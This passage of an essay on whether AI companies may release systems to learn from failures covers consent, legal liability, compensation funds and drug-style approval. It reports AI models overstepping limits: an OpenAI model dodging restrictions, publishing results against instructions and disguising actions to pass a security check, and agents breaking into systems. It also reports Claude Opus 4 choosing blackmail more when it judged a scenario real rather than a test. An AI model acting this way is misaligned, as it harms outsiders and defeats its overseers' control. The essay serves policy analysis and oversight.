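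To draw up his conditions, he sorted the rules in three research codes under general principles, such as doing no harm and treating people fairly, and then adapted them to technology. The table shows how each condition applies to the public release of a new chatbot model.

| Van de Poel's condition | A public chatbot release |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | Depends on the lesson. A developer can test for flattery in private, but can't easily predict what millions of people will use a chatbot for. |
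| 2. Monitoring of data and risks, with respect for privacy | Possible on the developer's own servers, but the most serious failures occur in the conversations that people most want to keep private. |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Met when the developer can withdraw the model and has decided what would make it do so. Impossible once people have downloaded copies. |
| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonably possible | Partly met by age limits, filters and restricted tools. None of them contains what a user does after following bad advice. |
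| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Met by the early stages of GPT-3, when OpenAI began with a small private group. Not met by a launch to everyone at once. |
| 6. Flexibility, without lock-in | Hard to maintain once businesses build software on a model and users become attached to it. |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | At risk if people lose skills or friendships that they would need when the chatbot fails. |
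| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefits | Easily met by most general-purpose chatbots. |
| 9. Clear division of responsibilities | Often unclear when one company trains the model, another builds a product on it and a third puts it to use. |
| 10. Informed subjects | Weakly met by general warnings to users. Bystanders usually hear nothing. |
| 11. Approval by a democratically legitimate body | Usually not met, because the company makes the decision itself. |
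| 12. Influence of the subjects over the experiment | Users can rate responses and complain, but have no say in when the company stops. |
| 13. Ability of the subjects to withdraw | Open to users, though people who depend on a chatbot may find it hard. Bystanders can't withdraw. |
| 14. Exclusion, extra protection or special benefit for vulnerable people | OpenAI planned stronger protections for teenagers, but only after it had released the product to them. |
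| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Doubtful where a few people in crisis run a serious risk and most users gain some convenience. |
| 16. Reversal of harm or, failing that, compensation | A company can restore an older model, but it can't reverse a death. |

Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, and he leaves it to public debate to decide when they do. This is sensible for a framework that has to cover sunscreens as well as nuclear power, but it also lets a company easily excuse its failures. Because the conditions aren't weighted, a developer could point to large benefits and a gradual launch without mentioning that nobody outside the company had approved anything.

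Some of the conditions also depend on others, so a company that fails one deserves little credit for meeting another that depends on it. Scaling up slowly (condition 5) achieves little if the developer isn't monitoring the right thing (condition 2), as OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering model showed. The ability to withdraw (condition 13) protects only people who know they are taking part (condition 10).

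The framework is better suited to bounded harm than to catastrophe. Van de Poel worries that people who try to foresee a technology's effects will focus on thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. Yudkowsky considers a disaster on that scale likely, and he assumes that the first attempt to prevent it must succeed. A framework built on gradual learning offers no way to handle that situation.

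### Testing in public with three principles

Millar and Heppner, of the University of Ottawa, ask for much less. They observe that even in the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, people would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release a vaccine widely and test its safety afterwards. Yet companies regularly test AI on the public this way. Millar and Heppner define "safety-critical" technology as any technology whose use poses significant risks to people's physical or mental well-being, whatever its maker calls it. They want developers who test such technology in public to borrow three principles from medicine, but they don't call for randomised trials or burdensome testing before release.

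The first is informed consent. At a minimum, people should know that they are subjects of an experiment, what it is for and what risks are foreseeable, and have a meaningful chance to opt out. Millar and Heppner add that the usual licence agreements wouldn't meet this requirement.

The second principle is the standard of care. Doctors who test a new treatment may not withhold the best proven one from their patients without good reason to think the new one is at least as good. Likewise, a developer must leave a machine's existing safeguards in place during a test. Uber broke this principle when it switched off a car's factory-fitted emergency braking while testing its own driving software. For a chatbot, the obvious standard is the model people already have. A new version shouldn't handle a conversation about suicide worse than the version it replaces, even if it writes better code. OpenAI's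 flattering update would have failed to meet this standard because it replaced a safer model, even though users liked it.

Developers should report adverse events, as drug companies report serious reactions to their products. Public reports would give users the information they need to consent. The industry could also agree in advance to halt a test when harms exceed a set level, which would make it harder for a company to decide after an accident that the damage was acceptable.

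The second and third principles protect people whom nobody could ask for consent, such as bystanders, who benefit when a safeguard stays on or a test stops. These principles would also burden companies much less than most other proposals would. But the standard of care works only if there is something to compare the new system with. When an AI agent can do things that no earlier system could, its predecessor's record is a poor guide to what would be safe.

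### Consent in the EU AI Act

The European Union legally requires consent for certain AI tests. Article 60 of its AI Act allows developers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market if they follow a testing plan. At first, Article 60 covered a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and policing. Article 61 requires developers to give subjects clear information about the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause, and then to obtain their freely given informed consent before the test begins.

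Under *Article 61*, the developer must also explain how subjects can ask for the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions to be reversed or disregarded, and give them a dated record of their consent. According to *Art. 61 AI Act*, a summary of the rules by the German firm DATUREX, subjects can withdraw at any time without any disadvantage. The right to a reversal works well for a system that ranks job applicants, since an employer can ignore the ranking and start again. It would be less useful to someone who had already acted on a chatbot's advice.

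These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Union amended the Act a few weeks earlier to extend Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A new *Article 60a* lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in a further group of products, under national frameworks that must include a testing plan and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the wider testing rules have also applied since 2 August.

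The amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Oddly, a developer today needs job applicants' consent under the Act to test a hiring tool on them, but it can skip the test and sell the tool without that consent and without yet meeting the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A public chatbot release mostly falls outside these two articles. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because hundreds of millions of people use it, and the articles cover only tests done before a system reaches the market. A company that releases a model early to learn from it therefore faces weaker consent requirements than one that runs a small, organised trial of a high-risk system. The Act also defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 61*,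 so it is unclear whether bystanders have any right to be asked. Still, the EU's rules count against the claim that consent is unworkable for AI, because legislators considered it practical enough to require from any company that tests a hiring tool.

### Could developers learn the same things with less harm?

The Nuremberg Code, the Belmont Report, the standards for challenge trials and van de Poel's first condition all require researchers to look for a less harmful way to learn. Whether there is a less harmful way than releasing an AI system depends on what researchers want to learn.

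Developers can learn a good deal from models they build to misbehave. Researchers might train a model to pursue a hidden goal, for example, then check whether their tests reveal it and whether further training removes it. Nobody outside the laboratory is at risk, and because the researchers planted the fault, they know whether a test has missed it. They can't know this about faults in a publicly released model if nobody notices them. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and researchers can't plant a fault they haven't thought of.

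Simulated users are useful for studying dangers that would be cruel to study on real people. A developer can test how its model responds to a long conversation about suicide by having clinicians write the user's side, and can repeat the conversation hundreds of times with small changes. OpenAI used difficult long conversations of roughly this kind to test its update to GPT-5. Simulations are weakest at showing how common a problem is, or what people will do with a product that nobody has used before.

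Volunteers could supply some of that information, as long as the failure isn't too rare. If a failure affects one user in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 volunteers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily find that many. If it affects one in a million, the developer needs about three million volunteers, and a trial that large is itself a large public release.

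Testing on many volunteers isn't enough if they differ from the public. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) cites an analysis of 130 AI medical devices that US regulators had approved. Of these, 93 had not been assessed at more than one site, so nobody could be sure how they would work elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues suggest subtracting each test's ethical harm and cost from the value of the information it provides, then choosing the test with the highest total, but they warn that the total can hide who is harmed.

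That warning matters here because a responsible trial would turn away people in a mental health crisis, and some of the worst failures involve them. Excluding them would make the trial safer but its results too reassuring. A developer can reduce this problem by using simulated conversations for the most dangerous cases, then admitting vulnerable people gradually, with human help available. Some of them would still be at risk, but they would have far more protection than in an ordinary launch.

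Another possibility is to limit use to a company's own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a recent example, a model built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. It once published its results on a public site, despite instructions to share them only inside the company. Another time it disguised what it was doing to get past a security check. Each step in a sequence could look acceptable, yet the sequence could still lead to something that nobody would have approved.

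OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. The company paused staff access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

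OpenAI presents this as evidence for iterative deployment, and it is good evidence that tests before any real use aren't enough. It is much weaker evidence for releasing models to the public, because the company found and reduced the problem while only some of its own staff had access. OpenAI may have been able to learn some of this without real use. Its old tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, and it could have first tried the longer tests it now plans. Limiting access also didn't keep the effects inside the company. Outsiders saw the results that the model had published and built on them before OpenAI took the post down. They came to no harm, but a future leak might involve something more dangerous.

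Staff are also unusual users. They are technically skilled, mostly use the model for work, and are more likely than a lonely teenager to notice that something is wrong. They may not feel free to refuse their employer, and the Belmont commission warned that pressure from people in authority can undermine consent. Staff use is still a close match for real use of a coding agent, but it would miss many of the important effects of a chatbot that people turn to for comfort.

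With all these methods, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 an invented scenario in which it could use blackmail, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail 55.1 per cent of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5 per cent of the time when it concluded that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the conclusion caused the behaviour, since the same reasoning could have produced both. But the gap is large enough that developers shouldn't assume a model that behaves well in a test will also behave well outside it.

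The possibility that a model can tell a test from real work is probably the best argument that some real use is necessary. The remedy is to give the model real tasks, which staff or volunteers can supply, and watch it closely. A public release would supply many more tasks, but the developer could check a much smaller share of them, and a model that can tell a test from real work may also be able to tell when nobody is checking.

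## Who bears the harm, did they agree to it, and what are they owed?

Matthew Raine told a US Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025 that his 16-year-old son, Adam, died on the day Sam Altman spoke at TED about getting feedback on AI "while the stakes are relatively low". Raine put the question "low stakes for who?" to the senators and Altman in his *Written Testimony* (2025).

Altman was comparing totals, while Raine was asking what each person stands to lose. Adam lost everything he had, however low the stakes were for the world. Both men can be right, but the argument for early release is based only on the total.

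Raine demanded that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. Taken literally, that asks too much, because no company could guarantee the safety of a product with hundreds of millions of users. But his narrower charges don't depend on that demand. He said that Adam's death was avoidable, that according to press reports OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google to market, and that the company's systems flagged messages like Adam's but nobody told the parents. Raine is suing OpenAI, so these are one side's claims. If they are true, the low total doesn't excuse OpenAI, because the company could have prevented some of the harm and still learned from the release.

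### Five groups of people

In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi complained that OpenAI was testing its products on "all of us" without consent, whereas volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part. But people differ greatly in how much risk they run and how much choice they have about it.

Adult users have the most choice, since they can stop using a chatbot whenever they like. They also get much of the benefit, as when someone asks a medical question and gets a good answer. This can be fair, but only if the user has some idea how often the answers are wrong. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued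 Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another suit, in which the parents of a Chinese woman allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Both users chose to ask for advice, but if the allegations are true, neither knew what they were risking.

Parents are supposed to consent on behalf of minors. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) required users to be at least 13 and anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission. But a parent's permission protects a child only if the parent knows about the danger, and the Raines thought ChatGPT was a study tool. In *Questions for the Record*, Raine told senators that ChatGPT had no parental controls when Adam started using it, and that the family would never have let him use it if they had received any warning. Another parent, who testified as Jane Doe, said Apple's app store marketed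 the chatbot service Character.AI as "fun and safe" for ages 12 and up, according to *ICYMI* (2025), a summary from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) reports that, on the day of the Senate hearing, OpenAI announced it would try to identify users under 18, restrict their conversations about suicide and let parents block access at certain hours. Children benefit from chatbots, and they will live longest with the stronger systems that today's lessons are supposed to make safe, but a child who dies at 16 gets none of that later benefit.

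Users in mental distress, whether adults or children, can close the chat window, but their illness may impair the judgement they need to do so. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A chatbot that agrees with a person's delusion may seem to them like the only one who understands. Others in distress may get help from a chatbot, so shutting them all out would also do harm. But OpenAI already recognises some of these users from their conversations, so it can't treat them as anonymous.

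Bystanders never used the system, so nobody informed them or gave them a chance to refuse. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) gives examples of AI agents acting without human direction, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. People whose records are in such a database benefit from AI only in the general ways that everyone does.

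A chatbot can also endanger bystanders through its user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The victims had no choice in either case, but OpenAI's responsibility is harder to establish here than when its own agents break into a computer, because the gunman made his own decision.

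The last group is people whom an organisation judges using software it has bought. The US health company Optum sold an algorithm for finding patients with complex conditions who would benefit from preventive care. De Kok explains in *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm* that the algorithm relied on biased spending data and overlooked more than half of the Black patients with such conditions. Past spending is a poor guide to need when some patients have received less care than others who were equally ill.

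Most of these patients didn't know how their data was being used, so they couldn't refuse or complain. A patient the software passes over never hears from the clinic. According to de Kok, Optum first responded by stressing improvements to future versions and did not acknowledge the harm already done. Those improvements might help later patients, but not the ones who had already missed out.

On the whole, the groups with the least choice also gain the least. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) argues similarly that, with advanced AI in general, developers and their customers get most of the benefits, while third parties who have no choice bear most of the risk.

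### What terms of service establish

OpenAI's 2024 terms included the sentence "By using our Services, you agree to these Terms." That sentence can help create a contract, but it doesn't amount to informed consent, and it can't bind a bystander.

OpenAI's terms also limit what users can recover. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, an entry in a database of online terms, the company caps its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is more, and accepts none for indirect losses. Someone who pays $20 a month could claim at most $240, and a free user at most $100. Courts in some places may refuse to enforce such a limit, especially after a death. Still, these terms mainly spare the company the cost of its failures, so it is odd to cite them as evidence that users accepted the risks of an experiment.

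A user would struggle to find better terms elsewhere. ConductAtlas found similar clauses on 287 of the 352 platforms it covers, so anyone who refused to accept them would have to give up much of the internet.

A company's terms of service can also make its failures harder to learn from. *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* reports that when Jane Doe tried to hold Character.AI accountable, the company argued that her son had bound her to its terms by signing up at 15. She told senators that this forced her into arbitration, a private alternative to court, and might have limited the company's liability to $100. Raine wrote that no company should be able to hide evidence of harm to children behind "fine print". The argument for early release also supports his view, because if failures are valuable for what developers learn from them, a company shouldn't be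 free to settle disputes over them where other developers, regulators and parents can't see the evidence.

A specific warning at the right moment would matter more morally. If an adult asks a chatbot how to reduce her dose of a medicine, and it tells her plainly that it makes dangerous mistakes about doses, she has at least had a chance to protect herself.

### Has the public agreed?

Polling doesn't suggest that the public has collectively consented where individuals haven't. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted in late September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The majority included 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

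This is good evidence that Americans don't accept the pace, but weaker evidence about early release. The pollsters didn't ask whether companies may release imperfect systems to make later ones safer, and some respondents may have had other concerns in mind. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. About half of adults also said it was highly important for the government to promote innovation.

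Even a favourable poll wouldn't authorise anything, because people who answer a pollster aren't making a decision and don't have to live with its results. Americans also can't accept a risk on behalf of the rest of the world. Mathias Habib, one of the youngest victims in the recent suits against OpenAI, was 15 and lived in Lebanon. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) quotes his father as saying that Mathias wouldn't have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk. His father may be wrong, since people often do things they know are risky. But neither of them could vote in the United States, where OpenAI is based.

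The companies could reply that hundreds of millions of people show their support by choosing to use chatbots. This choice shows that users find chatbots worth having, but it is weak evidence of how fast people want the technology to develop, because one person's refusal to use a chatbot wouldn't slow it down. Someone can use a chatbot and still want slower development, just as a commuter can drive to work every day and still want a lower speed limit.

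President Trump's government could restrict AI, but he has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Because he won an election, his decision has more authority than a poll, even though 67 per cent of adults disapprove of how he is handling AI. However, voters who disagree with him have no obvious alternative. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job on AI, 39 per cent said that neither could be trusted.

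Deciding not to slow AI down is also different from deciding that its victims should bear their own losses. When a legislature does nothing, the ordinary law on negligence and dangerous products still applies, so companies keep the duties they already had. Legislators may also fail to act because of deadlock or a lack of time, rather than because they approve of what companies are doing. Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Those leaders can hardly treat the lack of regulation as a sign that the public has deliberately given them permission.

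### Does paying for a harm make it permissible?

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the crew of a steamship kept it tied to someone else's dock during a violent storm. The ship stayed safe but damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently, but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage. Otherwise, the dock's owner would have paid to save another person's ship.

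The case shows that someone can owe compensation without having done wrong. Suppose the argument for early release is right at every step, and the lessons protect more people than the failures hurt. The people hurt still bore the harm while others got most of the benefit, so they have a claim to compensation. A company can therefore compensate them without admitting that it should never have released the system.

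A company may not impose a risk just because it is willing to pay for the harm. Money can rebuild a dock and leave its owner roughly where he started, but when someone is killed, the money goes to someone other than the victim. A rich driver's plan to pay victims' families generously doesn't entitle him to run people over, and most of us would think worse of him for having budgeted for it. Compensation seems to be one condition for imposing some risks, in addition to whatever else justifies them. If nothing else justifies a risk, imposing it is wrong, and paying afterwards repairs only part of that wrong.

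Payment beforehand is different, because someone who accepts money to take a risk she understands has agreed to it. But the justification for exposing her to the risk is then her agreement rather than the money.

Compensation also helps test the claim that the benefits outweigh the harms. If they do, the people who benefit could compensate the victims in full and still be better off. A company that makes this claim but refuses to contribute is asking to keep the gains while other people bear the losses. The company could fairly reply that it doesn't believe its product caused the injury. It could also reply that the safety lessons benefit the public far more than they add to its revenue, in which case the public should help to pay.

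### What the courts have been asked to decide

In the United States, victims usually seek compensation by suing for negligence. They have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) points out that this is a serious obstacle for victims of AI, because they must name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, not building or releasing the system doesn't count as one. A court in an ordinary negligence case may therefore decide that a chatbot needed a better safeguard, but it won't decide whether the lessons from releasing it were worth the harm.

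The families suing OpenAI want to rely partly on strict product liability, under which they would have to show that ChatGPT was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. By 1 December 2026, 33 suits were proceeding together before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. According to The San Francisco Focal, a central question was whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families reply that OpenAI made defective design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

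Bystanders who sue face different defences. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a victim of the Florida shooting has argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct. If OpenAI wins on either this point or its argument that it had no duty to warn, bystanders like her husband could be left without a warning or a legal claim.

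State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits filed on 14 October 2026 by the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds, especially when addressing parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa's separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents comes closest to challenging the practice of learning from systems that can affect outsiders.

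In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began an inquiry into how seven chatbot providers built, tested and made money from their systems (Tech Policy Press, *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 15 October that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent safety incidents. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it doesn't show that either company broke the law.

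Public enforcement could change how companies behave, but it won't necessarily compensate anyone. The four nonprofit groups that sued in November are seeking a court order against the companies' conduct, not damages.

### A fund that pays without fault

The US vaccine injury programme takes a different approach, compensating people without requiring them to prove fault. Congress set it up in 1986, after lawsuits had driven some manufacturers out of the market. The money comes from a fund supported by a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. If the injury is on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The 1986 law capped payments for pain and suffering at $250,000 and allowed further payments for medical care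 and lost earnings.

The moral case for the fund is similar to the one in *Vincent*. Vaccination protects other people as well as the patient, so when a properly made vaccine injures a child, everyone who benefits owes the family something. If AI companies are right that they learn from their failures how to protect the rest of us, the same reasoning supports a fund for the people those failures hurt. A levy on AI services could pay for the fund, which could cover bystanders as easily as users.

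AI harms differ from vaccine injuries in two ways. Scientists can compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones and draw up a list of injuries. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, because the person may have been in danger already, and no list can include kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. A fund would work better for injuries that can be traced through records, such as a break-in by an AI agent or a wrong dose given in a saved conversation. Vaccines also pass safety trials before anyone pays the tax on them. A flat levy would charge careless and careful AI companies the same amount, so it would do little to prevent harm unless companies with worse records paid more.

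A fund that pays victims without proof of fault makes it easier to learn from failures, because a company that faces a lawsuit over every failure has a reason not to look for them. Much of what there is to learn may only be found by looking. Anthropic found most of its models' break-ins by searching its own records.

### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Neither method does much to deter a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one. As Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains, once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm might get.

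Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make AI companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when an AI system does a smaller harm that reveals a larger, uninsurable risk. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or coerces people into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. The system's misalignment happened to come to light in a survivable way, but the company couldn't have been confident that it would. Weil would therefore charge the company for the catastrophe it risked as well as the injuries it caused.

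Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one victim's punitive award:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>).

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, and *C*<sub>P</sub>/*C*<sub>T</sub> is the victim's share of the harm that a court could make it pay for. The last fraction measures how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk, compared with the average injury. *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury would also halve the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would cut the chance of catastrophe by only 10 per cent.

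Suppose a release injures 1,000 people, and each loses $1 million, half in medical bills and lost earnings and half in pain and suffering. The release also carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. If each life is worth $10 million, *N* is $80 billion. If the injuries are equal and equally connected to the risk, each victim gets a thousandth of *N*, or $80 million, in addition to compensation. For comparison, the table assumes that one victim in four can prove negligence, and that the company pays a fifth of the levy for a fund with the 1986 limit on pain and suffering.

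| | Negligence suits | Fund like the vaccine programme | Weil's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims who get paid | 250 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Payment to each | $1 million | $750,000 | $81 million |
| Cost to this company | $250 million | $150 million | $81 billion |

Weil's proposal gives the company by far the strongest reason to be careful, but it divides the money oddly. The release put everyone on Earth at risk, and at these values each person's risk was worth $10. The 1,000 victims would collect everyone else's $10. Several US states already take a share of punitive damages for public purposes, and a legislature could do the same here, perhaps to pay for safety research. This would serve Weil's aim of deterrence equally well, since deterrence doesn't depend on who receives the money.

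The size of the award also depends on how likely the smaller accident was. If it had a one-in-ten chance of happening, a company that would owe $80 billion afterward would pay $8 billion on average, a tenth of the risk it imposed. Weil's formula avoids this if *C*<sub>T</sub> is the harm expected at the time of release, since the punitive award then rises to $800 billion. But hardly any company could pay that, which is the same problem the award was meant to solve. Weil also writes that estimating *C*<sub>T</sub> mostly means working out how much harm the system actually did, which would bring the award back down to $80 billion.

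A jury would have to estimate *N* as well, and nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Weil suggests that specialists test whether a system could follow particular paths to catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so. Adding up the results would give a minimum, because the testers might miss some paths. The jury would consider only what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. Even so, two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a thousand, which in this example is the difference between $80 million and $80 billion.

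US law would also have to change. Courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on a harm that never occurred. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes.

Weil's proposal could also discourage learning. A company that might owe $81 billion after a revealing accident has a strong reason to prevent small accidents even if the larger danger remains, and perhaps to hide those that happen. Weil acknowledges that companies might prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger, and his formula is meant to limit this by giving the most weight to injuries closely connected to the catastrophic risk. A discount for companies that promptly report their own failures might make them less likely to hide accidents.

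Weil also concedes that the proposal fails completely if a dangerous system gives no survivable warning. If Yudkowsky is right that the worst systems will behave well until they can't be stopped, there will be no smaller case to bring to court. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems, according to Harvard College (2026). A developer would then need to find a willing insurer before it could train or release a system, and it might not find one. The November complaint cites a statement in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, a strict insurance requirement would amount to a ban on the riskiest systems, and insurers would decide which systems the public has to accept.

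## How would an approval regime like the one for medicines decide?

In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and that it works before selling it. The company can't leave it to insurers or juries to decide whether the drug is too dangerous to sell. The FDA also lets companies put people at risk to learn, but only under strict limits.

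### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug maker first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then must ask the FDA for permission to test it on people. The FDA's guide to this process, *Step 3*, says the application must include the animal results, how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trials. Reviewers have 30 days to study it. They can delay or stop a trial if, for example, it would expose volunteers to an unreasonable risk or the information for volunteers is misleading, but they rarely need to.

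| Stage | People who take part | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dosage | 20 to 100, usually healthy | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2: side effects and early signs of benefit | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3: whether the drug works, and less common side effects | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |
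| Phase 4: monitoring after approval | Several thousand patients | Varies | Not applicable |

Multiplying the three pass rates shows that only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Most volunteers therefore help test a drug that never reaches a pharmacy, and some suffer side effects without benefiting. So drug regulation accepts some harm to gain knowledge. But the volunteers have agreed to take part, early trials are small, and a company can't expose thousands of people until results from smaller trials justify it.

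The FDA also justifies trials and approvals differently. During a trial, the value of learning can justify exposing a few consenting people to risk. When the FDA decides whether a company may sell the drug, it compares the benefits and risks for the patients who will take it. A company can't win approval for a dangerous drug by promising that the drug's failures will teach chemists to make a better one. People who argue for early AI release use the value of learning to help justify releasing a system to everybody.

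Even a large trial misses some rare side effects. With 3,000 patients, researchers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, but only a 26 per cent chance if it affects one in 10,000. If ten million people then take the drug, the rarer side effect will harm about 1,000 of them.

Side effects that look like ordinary illnesses are also hard to notice. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Many people have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor couldn't tell which patients the drug had harmed. If a chatbot made suicide slightly more likely, the effect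 would be hard to detect for the same reason, unless researchers compared its users with similar people who didn't use it.

### Approving too soon and approving too late

A regulator can make two opposite mistakes. It can approve a harmful product, or it can delay or reject a good one.

American drug law grew mainly out of fear of letting dangerous drugs reach patients. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, recounts how a company launched a liquid medicine in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring makers to submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object.

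Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children around the world. Only 17 of them were born in the United States, where Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence. Some of the 17 were harmed because the company seeking to sell thalidomide had already given it to more than 1,000 American doctors. The doctors gave it to about 20,000 patients in what the company called trials, often without telling them that the drug was experimental, and the records were poor. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA more time to review drugs, required evidence that they work, and made researchers obtain consent from people in drug trials. It still allowed patients to take drugs before approval, but as part of a proper experiment.

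The number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after the new rules came in, and in 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the rules. Even after subtracting the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he estimated that their loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on everything they spent on medicines.

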